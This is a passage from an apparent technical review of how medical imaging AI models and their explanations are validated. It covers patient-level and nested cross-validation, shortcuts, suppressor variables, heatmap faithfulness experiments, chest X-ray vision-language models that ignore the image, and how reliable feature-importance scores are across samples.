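3. Take one candidate setting, such as "16 features and a learning rate of 0.0001". Select features and train on four inner groups, then score the model on the fifth. Rotate until each inner group has been the test group once, and average the scores.
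4. Do the same for every other candidate setting, and choose the one with the best average.
5. With that setting, select features and train again on all the patients outside the outer group from step 1.
6. Score this model once on that outer group.
7. Repeat steps 1 to 6 for the other outer groups and combine the five scores.

The patients in an outer group do not influence the features, the setting or the weights of the model that classifies them. This requires more computing time. Yagis and colleagues compared 20 combinations of two training settings. With five outer groups and five inner groups, that takes 5 × (20 × 5 + 1) = 505 rounds of training.

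The result estimates the performance of the whole procedure rather than a single model, because the five outer models may use different settings and features. A team that wants one model to deploy usually runs the inner procedure again on all its patients, and the nested score then estimates how well such a model will do.

Nested cross-validation cannot correct a split at the wrong level. Yagis and colleagues used it in all their experiments, including the one with random labels, where accuracy was about 95%. Their slice-level split put slices from the same people in every inner and outer fold.

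### Where to compute importance

Importance scores based on accuracy need to be measured on held-out patients, because on training patients they also reflect memorisation. Suppose covering the hippocampus lowers accuracy from 100% to 80% on training patients, but only from 70% to 69% on new ones. The network relies on the hippocampus, but most of what it learned there does not generalise to new patients. A large gap between the training and held-out importance scores is a warning of memorisation, so both are worth reporting.

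A claim about new patients also requires the data to be split by patient. The network that reached 95% accuracy on random labels was tested with a split by slice, so it could recognise patients from the training set. Covering a region that helps it recognise them would lower its accuracy on the test slices, so the region would look important for the diagnosis even though the labels were random. With a split by patient, accuracy would be about 50% with or without the region, and the region's importance would be zero.

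In cross-validation, a team can compute importance for each outer model on that model's own test group and then average the results. If the team instead trains a final model on everyone and computes importance on the same people, the data used to compute importance are no longer held out.

Held-out images are less of a safeguard for gradients, Grad-CAM and SHAP, which do not use the true diagnosis. Rumala computed Grad-CAM maps on the 26 new people for networks trained on each of the three kinds of split. In the examples of correctly classified Alzheimer's scans, the network trained on the split by person highlighted areas inside the brain, while the network trained on the split by visit also highlighted areas outside the brain. Rumala suggests that the leaky splits led to shortcuts. This is possible, but the examples are a few selected images, and the three kinds of network did not differ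 significantly in how well they diagnosed the new people, even though one produced more plausible maps.

### Repeated use wears out a test set

A test set stops being held out when researchers use its results to make decisions. Suppose a team tests 20 useless models, each with an expected accuracy of 50%, on the same 100 patients. The best will score about 59% on average. With 100 such models, the best will average between 62% and 63%. The inflation is usually smaller because versions of one model resemble each other more than this calculation assumes, but few teams record how many versions they tried. On a public dataset, many teams share the same test images, and nobody can count the attempts.

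Asare measured a related effect by combining six networks through a small additional model that learned how much to rely on each. When this model learned from the validation set, the combination was 95.75% accurate on the test set. When it learned from four fifths of the test set and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth, accuracy rose to 97.50%. No image was used to predict itself, and duplicates and images known to come from the same patient stayed in the same fifth. The additional model had instead learned how the test folder differed from the training folder, which nobody could do for future patients.

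A test set also stops being held out once a team looks at explanations for it. If the team sees that heatmaps for test patients highlight a scanner label, crops the label out and retrains the model, those patients have become part of development. Retraining may be a good idea, but the new model needs to be tested on new patients.

Many studies do not have separate data for tuning and testing. *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies* (2021), which covers neural networks for cancer diagnosis, found that half of the studies documented two or fewer data partitions. Some of their reported results may therefore come from the same data that the researchers used to choose the model.

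### Later patients, other hospitals and prospective cohorts

Even a fresh test set can resemble the training data in ways that future patients will not. Four common designs differ in how much they change:

| Test set | What is new | What often stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random split by patient | People | Hospitals, scanners, period and the way patients entered the archive |
| Later period | People and period, perhaps scanner software | Hospital and local practice |
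| External hospital | People, scanners and local practice | Use of an existing archive, which may leave out unclear cases |
| Prospective cohort | People whom the researchers enrol under a fixed plan | Hospital, unless several take part |

A random split by patient is the easiest design, and it tests whether the model learned anything that carries over to other people. But the test set can contain very few people. Kian Ara, Kubíček and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, tested networks for detecting abnormal retinal vessels in premature babies. Their test set had 98 images from only eight infants. The AUROC was 0.929, but leaving out one infant at a time gave values from 0.838 to 0.989. The number of patients therefore matters as well as the number of images.

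Testing on data from a later period is closer to actual use, because a hospital always applies a model to patients who come after those in the training data. It can detect problems caused by a software update or a change in who gets a scan. But even if accuracy stays the same, the model may still depend on something peculiar to that hospital.

Data from an external hospital can expose such dependence, provided that they really are external. Vangala and colleagues found that 82.9% of one brain tumour collection was also in another, although researchers use the two for "cross-dataset" tests. Asare wanted to test the six networks on a separately published dataset described as coming from a hospital in Bangladesh, but 71.8% of its 5,941 images were near-duplicates of images in the main collection. The networks' accuracies had been within about one percentage point of each other on the original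 test set, but they ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on the remaining 1,675 images. The network with the best validation accuracy did worst on these external images.

A model's accuracy may fall at another hospital because the scanners differ, the patients are sicker, or the doctors apply the diagnosis differently, and we cannot tell which from the drop alone. Good results at one hospital also do not guarantee good results at the next. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) write in *TRIPOD+AI statement* that "There is no such thing as a validated prediction model".

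A prospective cohort gives researchers the most control. They can enrol everyone who meets the criteria, including people with unclear symptoms, and store the model's answer before anyone knows the final diagnosis. This takes longer and costs more. A prospective cohort at the original hospital gives little evidence about other scanners, so it does not replace an external test. Any of the four designs can test the prospective validity of an explanation if the researchers specify the claim before running the test.

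### What reporting guidelines require

TRIPOD+AI is a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models in general. Its glossary requires evaluation data to be distinct from the data used for training, tuning and model selection, with no overlap in participants. A split by slice does not meet this definition. The glossary also says that evaluation data should represent the people the model is intended for, and it classes random splits and cross-validation as internal validation. TRIPOD+AI is mainly about predictions, and no item is devoted to heatmaps or importance scores.

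The *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* is more specific to imaging; its current version is Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024). Researchers who follow it report how they assigned data to partitions and at which level the partitions are separate, such as image, patient or institution. They also report tests on external data, any explanation methods they used, and how they validated those methods.

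Many studies report only some of this. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of research on inflammation around dental implants, scored studies against the CLAIM reporting checklist. They met 73% of the items on average, but none tested its model on external data or described the patients in each partition, and only one reported explanation methods.

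A high score on a reporting checklist does not prove that a study is sound. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* warns that guidelines for complete reporting and tools for judging methods are not interchangeable. For example, a team can meet the CLAIM item on partitions by reporting that it split the data by slice, though readers would then know to discount the accuracy.

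## Can a model predict new patients well and still have misleading explanations?

A model may predict new patients well for reasons unrelated to the disease, and even if it has learned something about the disease, the explanation may highlight the wrong features. Researchers still need good held-out accuracy before they can treat an explanation as evidence about a disease, because a model that has only memorised its training cases fails on new patients.

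### Shortcuts that are also in the test data

Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an article about the language people use for AI, reports that the network was moderately accurate but its saliency maps were spurious. It adds that the task should have been impossible for a model with any real understanding.

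The predictions could still reflect a real association. Diet may vary with age, sex or the clinic a person goes to, and a knee X-ray may contain traces of all three. A network that had learned these traces would stay accurate on new patients from the same clinics, and a permutation test would give it a small p-value. But a bright spot over the joint would not show that eating beans affects cartilage.

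A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Suppose 80% of X-rays with a pneumothorax and 20% of those without one show a chest tube. A model that predicts pneumothorax whenever a tube is present is right 80% of the time, both on the training data and on new patients, as long as doctors keep using tubes in the same way. If half of each group had a tube, its accuracy would fall to 50%. An external test set reveals the shortcut only if the other hospital uses tubes differently.

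Models can generalise poorly when the associations in their training data change or disappear, a problem that the COVID-19 pandemic made widely known. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) cites as an example the study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) of networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

Models can also use signs of one disease as a shortcut for predicting another. *RoentMod* describes software that adds signs of a chosen disease to a normal chest X-ray. When the researchers added signs of one disease, existing models also gave higher probabilities for other diseases. Some of these increases may be reasonable, because fluid in the lungs can look like pneumonia. But a model that had only learned which diseases tend to occur together would do the same, and a faithful heatmap for one disease could highlight signs of another.

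### Suppressor variables

An explanation can mislead even when the model has no shortcut. Suppose the brightness of the hippocampus on a scan depends on both the disease and the scanner's settings, while the brightness of a nearby muscle depends only on the settings:

x₁ (hippocampus) = signal + noise

x₂ (muscle) = noise

The best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise completely. Muscle brightness is a suppressor variable, a feature that carries no information about the label but helps a model remove noise from features that do. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, use the same two equations. With four people, the numbers might be:

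| Diagnosis | Signal | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Patient | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Control | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Control | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Muscle brightness takes the same values in patients and controls, so nobody could diagnose the disease from it. Yet the model needs it, because hippocampal brightness alone gives an AUROC of only 0.75, while the difference gives 1. The usual importance scores reflect what the model needs:

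| Score | Hippocampus | Muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Average size of SHAP values | 2 | 2 |
| Accuracy lost when the feature is shuffled | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| AUROC of the feature alone | 0.75 | 0.50 |

(The SHAP values are for the common version that treats features as independent.)

New patients would give the same scores, because scanner settings affect both tissues in their scans too. The misleading explanation is therefore not a result of overfitting. A team could correctly predict that shuffling muscle brightness will lower the model's accuracy on new patients. It would be wrong only if it concluded that the disease changes the muscle. To support that claim, the team would need to show that muscle brightness differs between patients and controls.

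Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a more general case, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others on linear models in neuroimaging. One feature is the label, coded as +1 or −1, plus noise with standard deviation s₁. The other is pure noise with standard deviation s₂, and the two noises have a correlation of c. The weights of the best linear model then have the ratio

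w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

If the noises are independent, the uninformative feature gets no weight. If c is 0.9, s₁ is 2 and s₂ is 1, the uninformative feature's weight is 1.8 times that of the informative feature. This is partly due to the features' units. Rescaling both features to the same spread reduces the ratio to about 0.8, and in this two-feature case the rescaled ratio can never exceed 1. But a reader would still see two strong features, even though only one is related to the disease.

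Suppressors can easily arise in medicine. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may compare a person's blood pressure with what is normal for their age. Gjølbye and colleagues describe a model that detects epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. A heatmap could highlight both regions, and a researcher might then report the unaffected one as a site of the disease.

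According to Haufe and colleagues, gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and permutation importance can all give importance to suppressors. A linear model's weights can too, so using a simple model doesn't avoid the problem. Testing faithfulness by removing features and measuring the loss of accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. Removing muscle brightness makes the model worse, so a method that highlights the muscle scores well. That score is correct for a test of what the model computes, but researchers often read the same map as showing which features are related to the disease.

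For linear models, the 2014 paper remedies this with the Pattern method, which replaces each feature's weight with the covariance between that feature and the model's score. Covariance measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the four-person example, it is 1 for the hippocampus and 0 for the muscle.

Gjølbye and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks with a method called PatternLocal. It approximates the network near one image by a linear model, then measures how each feature varies with that model's output among similar training images. On brain MRI slices with artificial lesions, its maps matched the lesions better than those of LIME, a common method that stops after the linear approximation. However, the researchers tuned each method's settings on images for which they knew the correct answer, and no such images exist for a real diagnosis. PatternLocal also needs training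 images that are roughly aligned with one another, which is more realistic for brain scans than for photographs.

### Images with known answers

*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) measured how much suppressors affect heatmaps, using synthetic images for which the researchers knew which pixels mattered. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels and contained a T-shaped figure, an L-shaped figure or both on a noisy background. The label depended only on the figures, so a correct heatmap should highlight only them.

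In one version, every background pixel had its own random noise, while in another the researchers smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels had similar values. With smoothed noise, a pixel just outside a figure contains much of the same noise as a pixel inside it, so a model can use the outside pixel for subtraction, like the muscle in the earlier example. The researchers tested 16 explanation methods on linear models and two kinds of neural network. Among other things, they measured the share of all importance that fell inside the figures.

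Most methods did worse with the smoothed background. In two of the tasks, the networks were between 99.5% and 100% accurate on test images with this background. In one, the figures could appear anywhere and in any of four orientations. In the other, the label depended on whether the T and the L were both brighter or both darker than the background, or one was brighter and the other darker. Yet in both tasks, a Laplace filter, which marks edges without using a model, beat nearly all the explanation methods.

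The edge filter succeeded partly because the researchers had to make the figures in the moving-figure task stand out strongly for the networks to learn it, which also made the edges easy to find. Edge filters failed in the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show from their artificial lesions, because those lesions had no clear edges. A network may need only part of a figure, and a map that highlights just that part should not count as wrong. Measuring the share of importance inside the figures avoids this problem, because it penalises only importance outside them. The results are therefore good evidence that a nearly perfect classifier can have poor heatmaps, but not that edge filters are generally better.

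### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Researchers often use heatmaps to look for shortcuts. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) on a model that classified pictures as horses or cars, and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark was more common in one class, so they concluded that LRP had revealed the model's shortcut. But they did not test whether LRP would have highlighted the watermark even if the model had not relied on it.

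Clark and colleagues tested this with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. These are everyday photographs, not medical images. The researchers prepared three versions of the data:

- In the class-linked version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the pictures in each class had it.
- In the last version, no picture had it.

For each version, they trained convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five sets of starting weights per split. They then tested every network on all three versions. The average AUROCs were:

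| Watermark in training | Class-linked test pictures | Balanced test pictures | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on class-linked watermarks had clearly learned the shortcut. They did best when the test pictures had the same link, but their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 without it. A team that tested only on data like the training data would have chosen these networks.

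The researchers then made two copies of each test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and applied five explanation methods: integrated gradients, two versions of LRP, Gradient SHAP (which approximates SHAP values with gradients) and deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation). They divided the average importance inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. If heatmaps reflect what a network has learned about the classes, this ratio should be much higher for networks trained on watermarks that were linked to the class than for the others.

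Instead, it was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it, whatever the network had learned. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the ratio they could explain by the presence of the watermark and by the type of training:

| Method | Watermark present or absent | Class-linked or balanced training | All three types of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
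| Integrated gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP, epsilon version | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP, alpha-beta version | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3% of the variation. The figures in the last column are higher because networks trained on images without watermarks assigned the watermark the most importance. Concluding from a bright watermark on a heatmap that the network had learned a shortcut would be correct only for the class-linked networks.

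The 3% probably understates the effect of training, because half of the pictures in the calculation had no watermark and training could hardly affect their ratios. The class-linked networks also consistently had slightly higher ratios than the balanced ones, so the maps contained some information about the shortcut. But even among pictures with the watermark, the two kinds of network were hard to tell apart with every method except the alpha-beta version of LRP.

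The heatmaps may also have been partly faithful in marking the watermark as important. Networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when some test pictures had them, so the watermark did affect their output. Balanced networks may have used the watermark's pixels to subtract the watermark from the picture of the animal underneath, which would make it a suppressor. Neither reaction involves a shortcut, but the heatmaps could not distinguish either from one.

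The main cause seems to be that the watermark stands out, because it brightens pixels and adds sharp edges. To separate these two effects, the researchers reversed the coding of the pictures, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white, and trained new networks. The pictures contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the epsilon version of LRP now gave the watermark's area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. So did integrated gradients for networks trained with watermarks.

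This can happen because integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives a pixel with a higher value a higher score for the same gradient, so reversing the pixel values can reverse the map. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta version of LRP still gave the watermark extra importance, which suggests they respond more to edges.

Some shortcuts, such as overall brightness, have no location for a heatmap to highlight. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, then darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar test pictures but only 0.64 when brightness was unrelated to the class. A medical equivalent is the memory clinic described earlier, whose scanner produced brighter images.

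The researchers separated each picture into hue, lightness and saturation, then measured the share of importance that went to lightness. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in brighter pictures, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness more importance in altered pictures than in unaltered ones only if the network had learned the shortcut. This shows that an explanation method can respond to what a network has learned, though deconvolution did no better than the others with watermarks.

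The exact percentages may not apply to medical scans. Clark and colleagues used one network design and each method's default settings, and the 45,000-scan study by Siegel and colleagues found that methods can rank very differently on photographs and brain scans. The mechanism is still a concern in medicine because many lesions are brighter than the tissue around them. A heatmap might highlight such a lesion because the network used it, or because the method would highlight any bright spot. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could add a bright marker to X-rays from both classes equally often and see whether the method highlights it.

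### Chest X-ray models that do not need the image

A vision-language model gives a written answer to a written question about an image. It can sometimes answer correctly without using the image, because the question suggests the likely answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, most of them about whether a finding was present.

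As a control, the study included MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model that received only the question. It got 55.3% right, a higher score than two of the five models that received the X-ray. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, it got 91.8% right because it usually answered "yes", which was always the correct answer.

The researchers then kept each question and replaced the X-ray with one from another patient. Sometimes the new patient had the same label for the finding, and sometimes the opposite one. A model that uses the image properly should change its answer more often when the label changes. The swaps covered the questions about whether a finding was present:

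| System | Accuracy on all questions | Correct answers that changed, same label | Correct answers that changed, opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 13.6% | 15.0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often in both cases, so its answers did not depend on the finding. The other three models clearly used the image, but they kept about half of their correct answers when those answers should have become wrong. An attention map for LLaVA-Med-7B may well highlight the lungs, but it would not explain the answer, which is always "yes".

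Removing the image is a more common control, but its results are harder to interpret. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three models that used the image either answered "no" to questions about findings or did not answer. Their accuracy on the questions they answered therefore depended only on how often "no" was correct.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", and always answers "no" without an image. If 60% of the correct answers are "no", removing the image lowers its accuracy by 10 points, from 70% to 60%. If only 30% are "no", the loss is 40 points, even though the model uses the image in the same way. Removing the image therefore shows how well a model can score without it, which is useful for judging a set of questions, but doesn't measure how much the model relies on the X-ray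 when it has one.

A swap is better for that purpose, but it cannot show which part of the X-ray matters. The researchers matched the new X-rays only on the finding in question, so an answer that follows the label could still depend on a chest tube. They therefore also covered the area a radiologist had marked as evidence. For the three models that used the image, this changed 17.5% to 33.5% of correct answers, while covering an equally large area in a corner changed 3% to 10%.

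Two radiologists who did the same test also changed only a minority of their own correct answers (38.4% and 13.3%). The marked area often did not contain all the evidence, so an answer that stays the same after covering is weak evidence that a model ignores the finding. On the task itself, the radiologists got 86% and 82% of a balanced set of 200 cases right, while the systems got between 50% and 73%.

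### Are approximate explanations good enough?

Haufe and colleagues blame much of this confusion on the lack of a formal definition of a correct explanation. Researchers usually invent a method first and then show examples where its output looks sensible. Haufe and colleagues want them to start with what a doctor, developer or regulator needs to know, turn that into a mathematical problem, and test methods on data with known answers.

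They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance to a feature only when that feature is statistically associated with the label. Muscle brightness in the earlier example would have to score zero. They argue that the property is necessary for many uses but not sufficient, since a chest tube is associated with pneumothorax and a method could give it importance and still have the property.

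The requirement also seems too strict for single features. Suppose a disease makes one hippocampus, on either side, smaller than the other, while controls have two small or two large ones. The left hippocampus may then be small in half of the patients and half of the controls, so its size alone is not associated with the diagnosis, but a model still needs it to make the diagnosis. *XAI-TRIS* includes a similar task, and Clark and colleagues count the relevant pixels as important because they used those pixels to construct the labels. A formal definition has to include such combinations and still exclude suppressors, which requires knowledge of how the data arose. Haufe and colleagues similarly argue that interpreting even a simple model requires such knowledge.

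*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that critics expect too much of post-hoc explanations, which are computed after a model is trained and include heatmaps and SHAP values. Critics object that these explanations only approximate the model's reasoning and can give doctors a false sense of understanding. Hatherley and colleagues reply that scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a decision either. An approximate explanation may still help a doctor predict how a system will respond to a different input.

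The best evidence Hatherley and colleagues cite is a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists used AI to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system also showed heatmaps. They were also more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that in other studies, explanations have sometimes made people rely too much on a system, or made people and AI perform worse together. They suggest remedies such as asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer.

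The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. If heatmaps help radiologists find more lesions, that is a good reason to use them, even if the maps also highlight suppressors. But this benefit does not show that the maps describe the model correctly. A map that highlights any unusual bright spot could help a radiologist look in the right place even if the network had used something else. Hatherley and colleagues accept that explanations may not reliably reveal when a model depends on a spurious association. The stricter standard of Haufe and colleagues is more appropriate for finding shortcuts or learning about a disease.

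Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns of another problem with learning about the world from accurate models. Methods that improve prediction often do so by distorting the model. The LASSO, a common example, reduces the weights of a linear model and sets many to zero, which makes the model less sensitive to noise. If the left and right hippocampus have nearly the same volume, the LASSO may keep the left and drop the right. The predictions remain almost as accurate, but a reader might conclude that the disease affects only the left side.

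Del Giudice's examples include a study by Luo and colleagues (2019), who used the shape of the cortex to predict whether a brain was male or female. Their model was 97% accurate, and they used its weights to map the main differences between the sexes. The map showed a few scattered regions, but the method assumed that only a few features matter, so it would tend to produce such a map even if the differences were widespread. If the sexes do differ in only a few regions, the assumption helps to find them, but the model's accuracy cannot show whether the differences are that limited.

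The fallacy can also lead researchers to reject a real difference. Sanchis-Segura and colleagues (2021) trained five kinds of classifier to predict sex from the volumes of brain regions. All five were between 86% and 90% accurate, and their scores for the same people had an average correlation of 0.87. But the classifiers relied on different regions, which the researchers took as evidence against typical male and female brains. Del Giudice objects that when many regions carry overlapping information, equally good models can use different ones, even if the underlying difference is stable.

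## Do explanations repeat across samples, training runs and hospitals?

Since equally accurate classifiers can rely on different brain regions, a researcher who publishes one model's ranking should check whether a second attempt would produce the same one. There are four kinds of second attempt:

| What changes | What stays the same | A suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| The image, slightly | Model and patient | Sensitivity, the largest change in the heatmap |
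| The training run | Training data, network design and test patients | Rank correlation between the two models' maps of each patient |
| The sample of people | Method and type of scan | Split-half reliability |
| The hospital | Method | Top-k overlap between models trained at different hospitals |

To test split-half reliability, researchers split the participants in half, train a model on each half, and compare the two sets of importance scores. One measure of agreement is top-k overlap, the number of features that are among the k most important in both models. It should be compared with the overlap expected by chance. Two random picks of 20 from 1,000 features share 20 × 20 / 1,000 = 0.4 features on average, so an overlap of ten would be far above chance. Overlap is weaker evidence when there are few features, as with Zhang and Tang's 14 groups of brain regions.

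### The same model on altered images

A heatmap that moves to another part of the organ when the scan contains a little more noise is of little use to a doctor. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, tested 11 explanation methods on ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images such as organ CT, retinal photographs and tissue slides. They used a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a transformer (ViT-Base) and the image part of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They defined sensitivity as

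sensitivity = largest value of ‖map(x + e) − map(x)‖ for any change e with ‖e‖ ≤ r

where r limits the size of the change to the image. A low value means a stable map. They also measured how faithful the maps were. For the insertion score, for example, they revealed the pixels in order of importance and recorded how quickly the model's confidence rose. For the deletion score, they removed pixels in the same order and recorded how quickly it fell.

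No method was best everywhere. SmoothGrad ranked best overall for ResNet-50 but near the bottom for ViT-Base. Methods differed far more in sensitivity than in infidelity, another measure of faithfulness, and those that did well on one often did badly on the other. Kowsar and colleagues conclude that "robustness is not a proxy for faithfulness".

The supplement to *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* reports results for single datasets. For ResNet-50 on one set of tissue slides, guided backpropagation, which tends to trace edges, was the second most stable of the 11 methods, with a sensitivity of 0.074. It was also second worst on both insertion and deletion, although most methods' scores on those two metrics were close together.

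Occlusion often had a sensitivity of exactly zero for ResNet-50. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to its fixed sliding window, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the same window gave a sensitivity of 0.898 on one set of organ CT images. On a set of microscope images, occlusion and a variant of integrated gradients both had a sensitivity of zero and had identical insertion and deletion scores. This would happen if both methods had returned blank maps, which are perfectly stable. Blank maps are plausible here because the network assigned practically every image to one class.

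Stability tests should also allow a map to change when the model's prediction changes. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) therefore compares maps only where altering the image leaves the prediction unchanged, because an unstable model can otherwise make a good explanation method look bad.

### Retrained networks

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, repeatedly trained one network design to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, on chest X-rays. They changed only details that should not matter, such as the random seed or the order of the training images. The networks were all about 76% accurate. To compare their explanations, the researchers trained a simple classifier to guess which of two networks an explanation came from. If M is this classifier's accuracy, then

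consistency = 1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|

averaged over all pairs of networks. Consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. It was 0.33 for SHAP, which means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. For integrated gradients it was 0.17, or about 92%. Combining three networks into one model raised the accuracy to about 81% but left the consistency of SHAP at 0.34.

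This measure can be too strict. If one network's maps were always slightly brighter in one corner, the classifier would distinguish the networks every time and consistency would be zero, although a radiologist might see no difference. It can also be too lenient, because it never compares two maps of the same patient. Two networks could give each patient very different maps and still score 1 if the maps looked alike as a group. A rank correlation for each patient avoids both problems. Arun and colleagues' image-by-image comparison also found poor repeatability for several methods, so the low consistency here is probably not just a product of the measure.

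Watson and colleagues contrast the networks with a support vector machine, which had a consistency of 0.94 on handwritten digits. They see this as evidence that randomness in training causes the networks' inconsistency. This is plausible, because training a support vector machine has a single best solution, which neither the seed nor the order of the images should change. But for the same reason, a support vector machine trained repeatedly on the same shuffled labels would also give consistent explanations.

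### New samples of people

A model's results can repeat almost perfectly on the same people and hardly at all on new ones. In *Machine learning prediction of cognition from functional connectivity*, Tian and Zalesky (2021) studied models that predict cognitive test scores from functional MRI. Each feature was a connection, a measure of how closely the activity in two brain regions rises and falls together, and 376 regions gave 70,500 connections.

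They drew 400 unrelated, healthy young adults from a larger archive, split them into halves of 200, and trained a model on each half. They did this 100 times. If aⱼ and bⱼ are the weights of connection j in the two halves, N is the number of connections, and m and s² are the mean and variance of all the weights in both halves together, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is

ICC = Σⱼ (aⱼ − m)(bⱼ − m) / (N × s²)

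The ICC is 1 for identical weights and around 0 for unrelated ones. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it also falls when the two sets of weights differ in scale. For example, weights of 1, 2 and 3 in one half and 2, 4 and 6 in the other have a correlation of 1 but an ICC of only 0.125. Tian and Zalesky first put both halves on the same scale, which makes the ICC equal to the correlation.

They compared models of three cognitive scores with models that predict a person's sex:

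| Model | ICC, cognitive scores | ICC, sex |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso (sets many weights to zero) | 0.01–0.04 | 0.29 |
| Ridge regression (shrinks all weights) | 0.11–0.15 | 0.34 |
| Kernel ridge regression (compares whole scans) | 0.16–0.25 | 0.48 |

The cognitive models had some predictive power. Their predictions for the other half correlated with the actual scores at 0.14 to 0.32, compared with more than 0.7 for sex. But the weights of one lasso model were almost useless for predicting the weights of the next. When the researchers refitted the lasso and ridge models to the same people, the ICC was above 0.99, so the low values came from changing the people, not from the fitting.

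Testing each connection separately, with correction for multiple tests, did not help. Only 24 to 36 of the 200 half-samples contained any significant connection for the cognitive scores, while all 200 contained at least one for sex.

Many studies instead report how well the weights agree between cross-validation folds. Tian and Zalesky show that this overstates reliability. The training sets of different folds share most of their people, so the weights agree partly because they were fitted to the same data. They recommend comparing models trained on separate groups of people where possible. They also caution that their results for healthy adults may not apply to models that diagnose disease.

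Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, replied with a much larger sample of 5,260 children, or about 2,630 in each half. They predicted 36 measures of cognition, personality and mental health from 87,571 connections. As well as the original weights, they used the Pattern method described earlier, which replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's score. For kernel ridge regression, the averages were:

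| Measures predicted | Prediction accuracy (correlation) | ICC, original weights | ICC, each connection tested alone | ICC, Pattern method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Personality | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Mental health | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The two studies agree more than they first appear to. Tian and Zalesky also found the Pattern method more reliable on average than the original weights, but its ICC stayed below 0.4 even with 400 people in each half. Chen and colleagues got similar values at that sample size. Their new finding is that the Pattern method becomes much more reliable with thousands of people, while the original weights remain unreliable. They recommend against interpreting the original weights at all.

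The two studies disagree about how accuracy relates to reliability. Tian and Zalesky found that dividing the brain into more regions improved predictions but made the weights less reliable, which they describe as a trade-off. Chen and colleagues found no general trade-off. Among the 36 measures, those that kernel ridge regression predicted better also had more reliable importance scores, with a correlation of 0.78 for the Pattern method and 0.97 for the original weights. This makes sense because a strong association should be easier both to use for prediction and to find again.

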